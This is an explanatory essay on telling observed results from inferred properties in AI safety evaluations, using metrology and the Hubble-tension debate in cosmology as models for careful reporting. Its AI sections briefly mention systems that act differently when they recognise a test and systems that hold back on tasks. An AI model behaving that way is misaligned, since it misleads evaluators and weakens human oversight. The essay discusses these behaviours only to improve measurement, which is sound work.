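# Reporting inferred rather than observed properties in AI safety evaluations

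## What is observed and what is inferred in an evaluation

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system could cause serious harm, or would tend to. Evaluators give the system tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, answering questions about growing a pathogen, or completing a long office job that includes an easy chance to cheat. They log what the system does, and a person, a program or another AI system grades the logs. Developers test their own systems before release, and government institutes and independent organisations also run tests. Most of the results reach the public in system cards and risk reports. A system card, which a developer publishes alongside a new AI system, describes the system and lists the tests and scores. A risk report presents an argument, based on the scores and on facts about safeguards, about how likely the system is to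 cause a particular harm.

At the end of the testing the evaluators have records: this run passed, that run failed, here the system deleted a file. An *observed result* is what the test recorded under stated conditions, such as 84 passes in 100 runs with a certain set of tools and a certain time limit. Few readers of a system card care about those 100 runs for their own sake. They want to know what the system can do, how it will behave in situations that nobody tried, and how much danger follows. Each of these is an *inferred quantity*, whose value follows from the observed results only with the help of further assumptions. Those assumptions, statistical and substantive together, make up the *measurement model*. (AI researchers also call a trained AI system a "model", which is a different use of the word.)

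Inference is a legitimate method, and the only one cosmologists have for finding the Hubble constant, the current expansion rate of the universe. It becomes a problem when readers mistake an inferred quantity for an observed one, because they then don't ask about the assumptions behind it.

### Readings and outcomes

Metrology, the science of measurement, has had a long time to work out how to separate what is observed from what is inferred. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), formed by seven international organisations in 1997, maintains the field's two standard references. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM) is a dictionary, now in its third edition (JCGM, 2012). The GUM is a set of documents on how to express measurement uncertainty. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) introduces the set, and JCGM (2020) explains how to build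 measurement models.

An instrument's *indication* is the state it ends up in: digits on a display, marks on a questionnaire, bits in a memory. A *measurement outcome* is a claim about the object, with a value and usually an uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* draws this distinction and gives an example of an outcome: an object has a mass of 20±1 grams with a probability of 68%. In an AI evaluation, the instrument is the whole apparatus of tasks, tools, time limits and grader. "84 passes" describes that apparatus, while "this system succeeds at 84% of such tasks" describes the AI system. The two are easy to confuse because the number is the same. AI evaluation now uses "score" about as loosely as metrology once used "measurement result", which in the previous edition of the VIM could mean an indication, an uncorrected value or a corrected one, depending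 on context.

Eran Tal's *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012), a dissertation that draws on case studies with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a model-based account of how indications lead to outcomes. To measure a physical quantity, on this account, is to estimate the value of a parameter in an idealised model of a physical process. Wendy Parker's *Computer Simulation, Measurement and Data Assimilation* retells one of Tal's cases, a measurement of the gravitational constant G. Physicists hang a block from a fibre between two heavy masses and time its swings. In theory, the frequency changes with the angle between the block's resting position and the masses, and the size of the change depends on G. But the theory assumes a perfectly rigid fibre and a uniform background gravitational field, which no laboratory has. The physicists therefore correct for both,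 attach an uncertainty to each correction, and combine the uncertainties in an "uncertainty budget". If the background field had been different, the same swings would have given a different value for G, which is why Tal denies that anyone can read an outcome directly from the indications.

Measurement requires more than choosing assumptions and calculating a value from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the assumptions also have to fit what people already know about the quantity and the apparatus, and results from different instruments and methods have to agree within their uncertainties. Such agreement is hard to achieve even in physics. Parker notes that precision measurements of the gravitational constant, G, had become inconsistent with one another. Because G is a constant of nature, at least one of the stated uncertainties must have been too small.

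Parker also sorts measurements by the layers of inference between the apparatus and the outcome. In *direct* measurement, the reading is already a value for the quantity of interest, and any calculation only corrects it. For example, a rain gauge gives rainfall depth, and the meteorologist adjusts for rain that the wind carried past. *Derived* measurement uses a reliable principle to calculate the quantity from other quantities, as when relative humidity is calculated from air pressure and two thermometer readings. *Complex* measurement combines several measurements to get a more informative outcome than some of them would give alone. A simple example is averaging a person's weight from three scales, which assumes that the scales' errors are independent.

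In AI evaluation, a pass rate on a fixed set of tasks is close to a direct measurement. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is derived. If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance over ten tries is 18%. A single capability score from dozens of benchmarks is a complex measurement, and evaluators often compute it with item response theory, a family of statistical methods from exam scoring.

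### Saying what the number is about

The *measurand* is the "quantity intended to be measured", in the words of JCGM's vocabulary. Stating it fully takes care, as JCGM's guide to measurement models shows with the example of a machined part whose cross-section is slightly lobed. If the part is a piston, its diameter is that of the smallest circle around the profile, because the piston has to fit into a cylinder. If the part is the cylinder, its diameter is that of the largest circle inside the profile. "The success rate of this AI system on software tasks" is also incompletely defined. It doesn't specify whether the system gets one try or the best of ten, whether it has a search tool, or how much *elicitation* (the work of finding the prompts, tools and training that bring out a system's best performance) was done beforehand. No number of runs can settle the value until these conditions are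 specified. Metrologists call the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete definition *definitional uncertainty*, and JCGM treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand.

Measuring something can also change it. A voltmeter draws current, so a battery's voltage may drop while the meter is connected, but an engineer can calculate the undisturbed voltage from the reading and the internal resistances of the battery and the meter. An AI system may recognise that it is being tested and act differently as a result, which evaluators call *evaluation awareness*. Evaluators have no comparable way to calculate how the system would have acted otherwise.

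Some properties, such as reading comprehension and anxiety, are *latent variables*, which cannot be observed directly and which researchers estimate from the pattern of many observed results. An AI system's "cyber capability" and "honesty" are also latent variables. A measurement model can fit the observed results very well without showing which property they reflect. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property people say it measures. Psychologists check it partly by seeing whether differently built tests of the same property agree.

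The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the dispute over how much such checks prove. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Anna Alexandrova accepts the checks in principle but objects that researchers on well-being often avoid any theory of what well-being is, which turns validation into a technical exercise. Michell makes the more basic objection that psychologists take for granted that their attributes are quantities. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that the fit of a statistical model tests this indirectly. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that concepts such as poverty have too many aspects for a single scale. This last problem is probably the most serious one for AI safety, where "honesty" may refer to several habits that do not vary together.

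A quantity is *identifiable* if the data, given the measurement model, could determine a single value for it. Suppose the grader might pass some failed runs. A pass rate of 84% then fits an AI system that succeeds 84% of the time under a perfect grader and, equally well, one that succeeds 80% of the time under a grader that passes a fifth of the failures, since 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. A million more runs would not distinguish these cases, but having people mark a few hundred transcripts by hand would, because it adds a different kind of data.

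### What more runs can and cannot fix

*Statistical uncertainty* shrinks as data of the same kind accumulate. *Systematic uncertainty* comes from possible bias in the procedure, and repetition does not reduce it because the same bias affects every measurement. JCGM's guide to measurement models gives the example of comparing a stainless steel mass standard with a platinum-iridium one. The steel is less dense, so the two standards differ in size, and their centres of gravity can sit at different heights, where gravity differs very slightly in strength. If the laboratory does not account for this, the result is off by about 3 micrograms, roughly the size of the standard uncertainty, however many times the weighing is repeated. Similarly, a grader that accepts a certain kind of wrong answer inflates the pass rate, and running more tests of the same kind does not remove the error.

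Uncertainty that does not come from statistical analysis can also be given a number. JCGM distinguishes uncertainties based on statistical analysis of repeated measurements (Type A) from those based on other information, such as a calibration certificate or long experience (Type B), and includes both in the same uncertainty budget. If an evaluator uses experience with similar graders to estimate how far a lenient grader might shift the pass rate, that estimate is Type B. It belongs in the stated uncertainty along with the sampling error, but evaluators who print an error bar often include only the sampling error.

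*Model uncertainty* is the spread of values that different defensible measurement models give for the same data. JCGM says that an uncertainty statement has to consider the choice of model, and warns that leaving out an effect can make the stated uncertainty unrealistically small. One protection is to measure the same quantity by unrelated methods. Physicists determined the Boltzmann constant, which links temperature to energy, from the behaviour of sound in a gas, from a gas's electrical properties and from electrical noise, each with its own measurement model.

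Metrologists have not settled what "uncertainty" should mean. JCGM's VIM defines it as a non-negative parameter that describes the dispersion of the values attributed to the measurand. JCGM's introduction to the GUM calls it the doubt about the true value that remains after measuring. Minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record an attempt to add the "doubt" wording to the next edition of the VIM. Of some 450 people who voted in a webinar in July 2025, two thirds were in favour, but half also wanted more justification, and the draft that went out for a vote keeps the old definition. The disagreement matters somewhat for AI safety because many of the doubts there, such as whether the system knew it was being tested, have no agreed number attached, and a definition limited to a parameter leaves them out.

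### From 84 passes to a capability

Suppose an evaluation consists of 100 runs and the grader passes 84 of them. That count is the observed result, and reporting it requires almost no evidence beyond the log.

The obvious next claim is that the AI system's probability of success is near 84%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is roughly 76% to 90%. It assumes that every run has the same chance of passing and that the runs are independent.

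Often they are not independent. Say that the 100 runs are 10 tasks with 10 tries each, and that seven of the tasks pass on every try, two pass on six tries and one passes on two. The total is still 84. But anyone who has seen a task pass several times can now make a good guess about its other tries. The correlation between tries at the same task comes out at 0.5, and statisticians turn such data into an effective sample size:

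n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18

Here n is the number of runs, m the number of tries per task and ρ the correlation within a task. The 100 runs carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The standard error rises from 3.7 to 8.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens from about 7 points either side to about 17. (Seventeen points above 84% is 101%, so the simple formula is a poor approximation here. The Wilson formula with a sample of 18 gives 62% to 94%.) Ten tasks also give only a rough idea of how much tasks vary, and allowing for that would increase the 17 points to about 20. The JCGM introduction to the GUM describes this mistake, neglecting dependencies between inputs, as an unjustified simplification that can lead to wrong decisions.

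The width of the interval depends on the choice of measurand. If the evaluator only wants the success rate on these ten tasks, differences between tasks add no uncertainty, since all ten are in the data. Only chance variation between individual tries remains, and the interval shrinks to about 5 points either side. The 17-point figure applies to a different measurand, the success rate over all tasks of this kind.

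For that measurand, the evaluator has to assume that the ten tasks are a fair sample of their kind. Materials testers make the same assumption when they test a specimen and report on a batch, and JCGM notes that "the hardness of the material" is an adequate measurand only if the material is stable and roughly uniform. Evaluators seldom draw tasks at random. People write tasks that a program can grade, that finish within a few hours and that need no confidential data, and much real work does not meet these conditions. If tasks that are easy to grade are also easier to do, the true rate is lower than the estimate, and adding a hundred tasks written the same way would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

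The claim "the system has the capability" depends on a theory of what the tasks measure. An AI system that had memorised published solutions would pass with little of the skill, and one that held back or had a broken tool would fail despite having plenty of it. What a capability is, beyond success under favourable conditions, is a separate question. Whatever the answer, inferring a capability from a success rate is not a statistical step, and no confidence interval covers the chance that the inference is wrong. The claim "the system is dangerous" would also depend on who can use the system and what defences they meet.

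### Whether anything is simply observed

All this assumes that the 84 passes were directly observed, which a critic can deny. A grader determines whether a run passes, and the grader reflects someone's view of what counts as solving the task. The number of runs also depends on decisions. If the test server crashed during four of the sixteen failures, an evaluator could fairly exclude those runs, and the pass rate would rise from 84% to 87.5% (84 of 96). The critic concludes that every observation depends on theory, so nothing is directly observed and there is no real distinction between observed and inferred properties.

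In physics, too, it is hard to say where the instrument ends and the inference begins. Florian Boge, in *Models*, considers a charged particle that crosses a detector. It ionises a gas, the ions drift to a wire, and the signal passes through a converter and a series of computer transformations before a physicist sees one point on a track. Parker gives a more everyday example, in which a thermometer changes the temperature of a very small cup of hot tea. One can legitimately describe the measurement as direct, by treating the reading as a biased reading of the original temperature, or as derived, by treating it as a correct reading of the later temperature and calculating the original from it.

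So the critic is right that nature supplies no sharp line. Boge proposes one anyway and counts only the untransformed signal as an indication. By that rule the transcript of a run is the indication, and a grading program's "pass" is already an inference. One can take the rule or leave it. The critic's conclusion fails for another reason, which is that dependence on theory comes in degrees. A value may need few contestable assumptions or many, and people may or may not have tested those assumptions separately from the result that rests on them. In the example of the 84 passes the separate tests might look like this:

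| Assumption | A separate test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The log is accurate | Replay the logged commands in a clean copy of the test environment | Very little |
| The grader marks correctly | Two people mark a random sample of transcripts without seeing its verdicts | Borderline cases |
| Tries at one task have a correlation of 0.5 | Estimate the correlation again from new tasks | The estimate stays rough while tasks are few |
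| The tasks are a fair sample | Another team writes new tasks to the same specification, and the evaluator compares pass rates | Whether the specification matches real work |
| Passing shows the capability | Compare with differently built tests, and with versions of the tasks that memory cannot solve | Whether there is one underlying ability at all |

Each claim in the chain from 84 passes to a capability needs all the assumptions of the claim before it and at least one more. The claims therefore keep the same order even if one person counts as three assumptions what another counts as one. Ranking claims by number of assumptions can fail when the claims are unrelated. For example, counting may not settle whether a capability score is more inferred than an estimate of how often an AI system lies. In such cases, it makes more sense to ask which assumptions anyone has tested.

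Checking a grader also risks circularity, because it takes another grader. Thermometry had a worse version of this problem, since nobody could check a thermometer without some theory of temperature, or test the theory without thermometers. In Hasok Chang's history of the subject, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, scientists solved it over many rounds, using crude instruments to make the concept of temperature more precise and then using the more precise concept to build better instruments. People who mark transcripts by hand also make mistakes, but they are unlikely to make all the same mistakes as the grader, and an evaluator can find out from the disagreements that the marking rules were vague.

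A value far up the chain can still be good. The corrected temperature of the tea is closer to what the drinker wants to know than the raw thermometer reading. Parker mentions that scientists have used reconstructions of past weather, which combine observations with computer simulation, to rebut sceptics who distrusted the thermometer record of global warming. A success rate over a well-defined range of tasks, from an evaluator who tested the sampling and the grader, can deserve more trust than a bare count of passes from a grader that nobody checked.

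## How cosmology reports quantities that depend on a model

Space is expanding, so more distant galaxies recede faster. The Hubble constant, H₀, is the present-day ratio of a galaxy's recession speed to its distance. Astronomers give it in kilometres per second per megaparsec (Mpc), where one megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years. If H₀ is 70, a galaxy 100 Mpc away recedes at 7,000 km/s.

Cosmologists infer H₀ in two main ways. One uses the oldest light in the universe and depends on a theory of how the universe has expanded since. The other uses nearby stars and depends on a good deal of astrophysics but hardly any cosmology. The results differ by about 9%, far more than the stated uncertainties, a disagreement known as the Hubble tension. Cosmologists have not resolved it, but they can say which assumptions each value depends on and how much the value would change if an assumption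 were wrong.

### An angle and a calculated length

For roughly its first 380,000 years the universe was a hot plasma with pressure waves running through it. Then it cooled enough for atoms to form, and light could travel freely. Telescopes still receive that light as the cosmic microwave background (CMB). The distance the waves had covered by then, the *sound horizon*, appears in the CMB as a typical size of its hot and cold patches. A telescope records this size as an angle:

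θ = r / D

Here r is the sound horizon and D is the distance to the place the light came from, both scaled up to the present size of the universe. In *DESI DR2 Results II*, the main cosmology paper from three years of a large galaxy survey, Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) use an angle of 0.010411 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. They widened the reported uncertainty by about 75%, to one part in 2,000, to allow for different assumptions about the later universe.

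Nobody observes the length r. Cosmologists calculate it from how fast sound travelled in the plasma and how fast the universe was expanding at the time. Both depend on the densities of matter and radiation, and the relative heights of the peaks in the CMB's pattern supply the matter densities. H₀ then enters through the distance. In a universe without spatial curvature,

D = (c / H₀) × ∫ dz / E(z)

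where c is the speed of light, z is redshift (how much the expansion has stretched the light), and E(z) is the expansion rate at redshift z divided by today's rate. The integral runs from today, at z = 0, back to the release of the CMB, at z ≈ 1,089.

Evaluating the integral requires specifying how the universe expanded over that time. Cosmologists normally assume ΛCDM, the standard cosmological model, which has cold dark matter, a cosmological constant (dark energy whose density never changes) and usually six adjustable parameters. The integral then depends almost entirely on the matter fraction, the share of today's energy density that is matter. *A Review on Resolving the Hubble Tension via Late-Universe Physics* (2026) reports that the Planck satellite team inferred a Hubble constant of 67.4 ± 0.5 km/s/Mpc this way.

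If the real sound horizon were 7% shorter than calculated, the measured angle would stay the same. If the matter fraction also stayed the same, so would the integral, and by the two equations the product of H₀ and r would have to be constant. H₀ would then rise to 67.4 / 0.93 ≈ 72.5 km/s/Mpc without any change in the data.

Faster early expansion would have shortened the horizon by giving the waves less time to travel, and extra kinds of fast-moving, low-mass particles would have sped up the expansion. But in Abdul Karim and colleagues' formula, the horizon shrinks only as the 0.1 power of the effective number of such kinds, so a 7% reduction would take roughly double the standard number, 3.04. *Constraints on Neutrino Physics from DESI DR2 BAO and DR1 Full Shape* (Elbers, Aviles and colleagues, 2025) finds 3.23 ± 0.35 at 95% confidence when the number can vary in ΛCDM. Any other cause would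 also have to leave the rest of the CMB's pattern intact.

### A ladder of stars and supernovae

The local route needs the distances and redshifts of galaxies beyond about 100 Mpc, where the expansion of the universe outweighs the galaxies' own motions. Purely geometric methods seldom reach past 10 Mpc, so astronomers build a "distance ladder". *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual form. Astronomers first measure the distances of a few nearby objects geometrically, for example from the slight shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth orbits the Sun. They use these distances to calibrate Cepheids, pulsating stars whose period indicates their luminosity. Cepheids in somewhat more distant galaxies are then used to calibrate Type Ia supernovae in the same galaxies. These supernovae are bright enough to see at the distances where expansion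 dominates.

The distance ladder does not use the sound horizon, but it relies on astrophysics at every step. *A Crack in the Track of the Hubble Constant*, by the philosopher Gueguen (2022), describes the possible sources of error. Dust dims Cepheids, neighbouring stars blend with them and make them look brighter, and a Cepheid's luminosity depends on its age and chemical composition. An error in the nearest distances carries through to the final value of the Hubble constant. Edwin Hubble's first estimate was about 500 km/s/Mpc, far above current values.

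For a long time the two routes seemed to agree because both were imprecise. *The Hubble tension* (2026), a review of the past decade, reports that the satellite before Planck gave 70.5 ± 1.6 and the distance ladder then gave 73.8 ± 2.4, a difference that caused no concern. Planck's first results, in 2013, lowered the CMB value to 67.3 ± 1.2. The gap has remained since then, even as the uncertainties have shrunk.

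Casertano and colleagues' combined local value is 73.50 ± 0.81 km/s/Mpc. They compare it with 67.24 ± 0.35, which comes from Planck and two ground-based CMB telescopes under flat ΛCDM. The gap is 6.26 and the combined standard uncertainty is √(0.81² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.88, so the values differ by 7.1 standard deviations (7.1σ). Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, but a mistake in either measurement model could, because the 0.88 includes only the errors that researchers identified and estimated. A mistake in the distance ladder would have to be large. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so lowering 73.50 to 67.24 would require the supernovae to be about 20% more luminous than the calibration implies.

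One way to look for such a mistake is to leave out parts of the ladder. Casertano and colleagues report that removing the Cepheids hardly changes the central value. Replacing the supernovae with methods based on whole galaxies changes it by less than 0.1 km/s/Mpc, though it doubles the uncertainty. But Chen and Wang (2026), in *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant*, describe the ladder as a network with both shared errors and errors specific to each method. Methods that rest on the same few geometric distances will agree even if those distances are wrong.

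Gravitational lensing avoids the ladder. When a galaxy bends the light of a quasar (a very bright galactic nucleus) into several images, the light takes a different time to reach us along each path, and astronomers can calculate distances from the delays. In *TDCOSMO 2026*, Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026) obtained 71.1 (+2.4/−2.3) km/s/Mpc from 11 such quasars, again assuming flat ΛCDM. That value is within two standard deviations of both rival estimates, so it doesn't show on its own which is right. Combining it with results from two other methods that don't use the ladder gives a value 2.7σ above Planck's. The evidence for a real tension is therefore much weaker without the ladder than the 7.1σ discrepancy.

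### Quantities that trade off against each other

A *parameter degeneracy* occurs when two or more quantities can change together without changing the predicted data. The data then fix some combination of the quantities but not each one separately. In a well-known case from lensing, adding a uniform sheet of mass in front of the quasar and rescaling the distances to match leaves the images exactly the same but changes the inferred H₀. Birrer and colleagues break this *mass-sheet degeneracy* by also using the speeds of stars inside the lensing galaxies and counts of galaxies along the line of sight.

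The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) galaxy survey in Abdul Karim and colleagues' paper has another degeneracy. The pressure waves of the early universe also left a slight excess of galaxies separated by a particular distance, the *baryon acoustic oscillation* (BAO) scale, which works as a ruler. DESI's data on more than 14 million galaxies and quasars give the distance to a group of galaxies as a multiple of the ruler's length, but don't give the length itself. Under ΛCDM, the data therefore determine only H₀/100 multiplied by the ruler's length, and this product is 101.54 ± 0.73 Mpc. The standard calculated length of 147.05 Mpc gives an H₀ of 69.1 km/s/Mpc, while a ruler 7% shorter gives 74.2.

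To separate the two quantities, Abdul Karim and colleagues add an estimate of the density of ordinary matter, based on the amounts of deuterium and helium that formed in the first minutes of the universe. They get 68.51 ± 0.58, which is close to the CMB value, without using the CMB's pattern of hot and cold patches. The two values come from different data, but both methods calculate the ruler from the same physics of the early universe, so an error in that physics would shift both values together.

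### A limit that loosens when the model does

Neutrinos are very light particles of three kinds. Experiments on how they change from one kind to another show that their masses add up to at least 0.059 electronvolts (eV), or about 0.10 eV if the two heavier masses are the ones close together. The KATRIN experiment in Germany, which studies radioactive decay, puts the sum below 1.35 eV at 90% confidence. Cosmologists give far tighter limits. From DESI's second data release and the CMB, Elbers and colleagues derive an upper limit of 0.0642 eV at 95%, assuming ΛCDM. With the same data, the limit is 0.163 eV, about two and a half times as high, if dark energy is allowed to change over time.

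The estimate of neutrino mass depends heavily on what is assumed about dark energy because neutrinos have such a small effect on the matter density. In the early universe, neutrinos moved at nearly the speed of light and behaved like radiation. Later they slowed down and behaved like matter. The peaks of the CMB therefore indicate the amount of matter excluding neutrinos, while BAO distances depend on all the matter, and the difference is the neutrinos' share. By Elbers and colleagues' formula, a summed mass of 0.06 eV adds less than half a percent to the matter density. A small error in the assumed expansion history, which depends on dark energy, can hide a difference of that size or produce a false one.

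In the more flexible model, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density is

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. A cosmological constant is the special case w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

Elbers and colleagues also calculate the limits in a way that separates two effects. They hold the neutrino mass at one value after another, adjust everything else for the best fit, and see how the quality of the fit changes. The results follow a parabola closely enough to extend it below zero mass:

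| Cosmological model | Best-fitting sum of masses | Standard uncertainty | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΛCDM | −0.036 eV | 0.043 eV | 0.053 eV |
| Dark energy may change | +0.024 eV | 0.078 eV | 0.177 eV |

(The limits differ a little from 0.0642 and 0.163 because the statistical method is different.)

Under ΛCDM the best fit is at a negative mass, which is impossible. If the best fit were exactly zero, the uncertainty of 0.043 eV would give a limit of about 1.96 × 0.043 = 0.084 eV. The actual limit of 0.053 eV is tighter only because the best fit is negative. It is also below the minimum of 0.059 eV established by laboratory experiments, so taken literally it rules out every possible neutrino mass. Elbers and colleagues treat the result as a possible sign of an unknown systematic error, or of new physics that may have nothing to do with neutrinos, rather than as evidence that neutrinos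 lack mass.

So a limit can be tight because a model fits badly. When the model allows dark energy to change, the uncertainty nearly doubles, but about half of the loosening of the limit comes from the best fit moving up by 0.06 eV. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) describes a similar case, in which extra information about how galaxies cluster lowered the upper limit mainly by moving the estimate towards zero, without shrinking the uncertainty much. A reader who sees only the limits would mistake this for a gain in precision.

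Adding a free parameter to the model doesn't always loosen a limit, either. Elbers and colleagues get a ΛCDM limit of 0.0744 eV when they add supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey. The limit drops to 0.0586 eV if they then let w take any constant value instead of fixing it at −1.

A change in prior assumptions can even turn an upper limit into an estimate. *Cosmological preference for a positive neutrino mass at 2.7σ* (2025) applies two prior assumptions about how strongly dark energy varies to the same data. Assuming weaker variation gives an upper limit of 0.118 eV on the sum of the neutrino masses, while assuming stronger variation gives an estimate of 0.083 (+0.046/−0.039) eV, which looks like a tentative detection.

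It is not obvious which limit to quote. *Cosmology in Extended Parameter Space with DESI Data Release 2* (2025) calls it "debatable how much trust" the ΛCDM limits deserve, since dark energy that changes over time fits the DESI data better. Abdul Karim and colleagues put that advantage at 3.1σ when they combine DESI with the CMB, and between 2.8σ and 4.2σ when they add supernovae, depending on which of three collections they use. But *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) cautions that the advantage may depend heavily on the choice of datasets, supernova calibration and how models are compared, and that it disappears in some analyses. Until this is settled, quoting only one of the limits means assuming an answer about dark energy.

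### How cosmologists report such values

Cosmologists' simplest habit is to name the model next to the number. In their abstract, Birrer and colleagues give H₀ "in flat Λ cold dark matter cosmology". Abdul Karim and colleagues state both neutrino limits in one sentence of their abstract, each with its model. The label adds a few words and lets readers who doubt ΛCDM see which numbers depend on it.

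Cosmologists also publish a summary from an earlier stage of the analysis, before they make most of the contestable assumptions. For the CMB this is the angle, and for DESI it is a table of distances in units of the ruler. For example, the distance at redshift 0.934 is 21.576 ± 0.152 rulers. Someone who accepts the standard ruler multiplies by 147.05 Mpc and gets about 3,170 Mpc. Someone with a theory of a shorter ruler can multiply by a smaller number, without reanalysing 14 million galaxies. These summaries still depend slightly on a model, since DESI's analysts find the BAO scale by fitting a template that they calculate from a reference cosmology. But unlike a value of H₀ that assumes ΛCDM, they will still be usable if ΛCDM turns out to be wrong.

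Another practice is to repeat the fit in extended models, so that readers can see how far the answer moves. Abdul Karim and colleagues' values for H₀, in km/s/Mpc, are:

| Cosmological model | CMB alone | CMB with DESI |
|---|---|---|
| ΛCDM | 67.14 ± 0.47 | 68.17 ± 0.28 |
| ΛCDM, but space may be curved | 63.3 ± 2.1 | 68.50 ± 0.33 |
| w constant, but not necessarily −1 | 85 (+10/−6) | 69.51 ± 0.92 |
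| w may change over time | 83 (+20/−6) | 63.6 (+1.6/−2.1) |

The CMB alone gives an H₀ anywhere from 63 to 85, because curvature and dark energy trade off against it in the distance integral. The ±0.47 in the top row assumes that ΛCDM is correct. Adding DESI's distances breaks most of the degeneracy and narrows the range to 63.6 to 69.5. None of the four models then reaches the distance ladder's 73.5, so these extensions don't remove the Hubble tension, and the best-fitting model, in which dark energy changes, makes it worse.

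An extended fit covers only the alternatives someone chose to try. All four models in the table keep the standard physics of the early universe, so the table has no entry for a shorter sound horizon.

Cosmologists report systematic error separately from statistical error, and they estimate its size even when repeated measurements can't reveal it. For example, part of DESI's data comes from hydrogen gas that absorbs the light of distant quasars. Theorists disagree about whether the later motion of matter shifts the BAO scale in this gas, and in which direction. Abdul Karim and colleagues therefore add an uncertainty of 0.3%, which covers most of the theoretical estimates and raises the total uncertainty from 0.64% to 0.7%. For the galaxies, systematic error widens the uncertainty of the average distances by at most 9%, so measuring more galaxies will still make those distances more precise.

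They also release *likelihoods*. A likelihood is a function, implemented as software, that gives the probability of the observed data for any values of the parameters. Outsiders can use it to fit models that the original team never considered. Three groups have released different likelihoods for Planck's data, and Elbers and colleagues ran their ΛCDM analysis with each. They got neutrino limits of 0.0642, 0.0691 and 0.0774 eV. The choice of likelihood moves the limit by about a fifth, and an error bar from a single likelihood would not have shown this.

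DESI's analysts have to assume a reference cosmology to turn redshifts into distances before they can measure how galaxies cluster, and a wrong choice could bias the result towards the assumption. They check for this bias on simulated data, where they know the right answer. Elbers and colleagues made artificial galaxy catalogues from two simulated universes, with summed neutrino masses of 0.059 eV and 0.24 eV, and the standard analysis recovered both without bias. Abdul Karim and colleagues added a universe with changing dark energy to their tests, because the survey's first results had shown hints of it. As a result, they raised the systematic allowance for the ratio between the scale across the line of sight and the scale along it from 0.1% to 0.18%. Simulations can only test the method against known alternatives, not against physics that nobody has thought of.

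The last practice is *blinding*, in which the analysts can't see the answer until they have settled on the method. It guards against the common tendency to keep looking for mistakes while a result seems wrong and to stop when it seems right. DESI's software shifted the galaxies' redshifts by a hidden amount, so that the BAO scale appeared in the wrong place. While blinded, the team noticed poor fits at short separations and raised the minimum separation included in the analysis. They could not have known which way this would move the result. They removed the blinding in December 2024, after the analysis had passed its tests.

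This form of blinding would have failed for the absorbing gas, because traces of metals in the gas leave marks at known positions that would have revealed the shift. The team instead shifted the BAO peak itself and did not store the size of the shift anywhere.

Birrer and colleagues first saw their value of H₀ during a conference call on 23 September 2026, and they published it unchanged. Casertano and colleagues could not blind themselves in this way because they were combining results that were already public. Instead, at a workshop in Bern in March 2025, they included competing groups, voted on which methods belonged in the main analysis before anyone calculated anything, and committed to publishing the result whatever it was. This is weaker than blinding because everyone in the room knew roughly which methods gave high values, but it does rule out choosing the methods after seeing the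 combined result.

### Measurement or prediction

Cosmologists don't agree on what to call the early-universe value of H₀. Birrer and colleagues write that H₀ "can also be *predicted*" from the early universe, and keep "measurement" for the local methods. Casertano and colleagues contrast a value "inferred" from the CMB with one "measured directly". Gueguen calls both early-universe and local values measures, but says the early-universe ones are distinctive because obtaining them requires first assuming a cosmological model.

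Tal's account treats measurement as estimating a parameter in an idealised model, so the CMB value counts as a measurement. It depends on a theory, but so does the value of G from a swinging block. The light crossed the expanding universe to reach us, so the angle depends on the whole expansion history up to the present, and the CMB value is not purely an extrapolation from ancient conditions.

Whether 67.24 is a prediction or a measurement depends on how cosmologists use it. Parker's *derived* measurement calculates a quantity from others using a reliable principle, so someone who takes ΛCDM as established can use 67.24 as a very precise measurement of the expansion rate. In the Hubble tension, however, the reliability of ΛCDM is in dispute. Someone who compares the two values to test ΛCDM is treating 67.24 as a prediction of what H₀ would be if ΛCDM were true. There seems little reason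 to insist on either word as long as the number is reported as conditional on ΛCDM.

Local measurements of the Hubble constant assume no particular cosmological model, but the distance ladder they use still depends on models of dust, stars and supernovae. *A Review on Resolving the Hubble Tension via Late-Universe Physics* is referring only to cosmological models when it calls the local approach "largely model-independent". In *Elucidating cosmological model dependence with H0* (2021), Ó Colgáin and Sheikh-Jabbari accept that any smooth expansion history looks nearly the same at short distances, so a local value holds across cosmological models.

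Gaussian process reconstruction is a statistical technique that draws a smooth curve through data on the expansion rate and reads off H₀ where the curve reaches the present. Its users often describe it as independent of any cosmological model. Ó Colgáin and Sheikh-Jabbari tested this description by running the technique on more than 300 sets of simulated data and comparing it with a fit of the changing-dark-energy model above. A method that assumes less should have larger errors, but the Gaussian process had smaller ones, about 2.2 to 2.7 km/s/Mpc depending on its settings, against 3.3 for the explicit model.

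They attribute the difference to the rule used to smooth the curve. The rule ties expansion rates at different times together more strongly than models with changing dark energy do, so it implicitly excludes many of those models. They conclude that "cosmological model independence" has become a misnomer. The explicit model is safer in one respect, because its assumption is an equation that anyone can dispute.

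Gueguen's own concern is agreement between methods. In 2019 several new local methods gave values near 73, and many cosmologists took this as proof that the tension was real. She argues that such agreement means little until researchers have searched each method for unknown errors. Later lensing work partly supports her. The 2019 lensing result she describes was 73.3, with an uncertainty of about 1.8, from six quasars. Birrer and colleagues have 11 quasars and better telescopes, but their uncertainty is larger, at about 2.4, because they now fully account for the mass-sheet degeneracy. Part of the earlier precision came from assumptions about how mass is distributed in galaxies.

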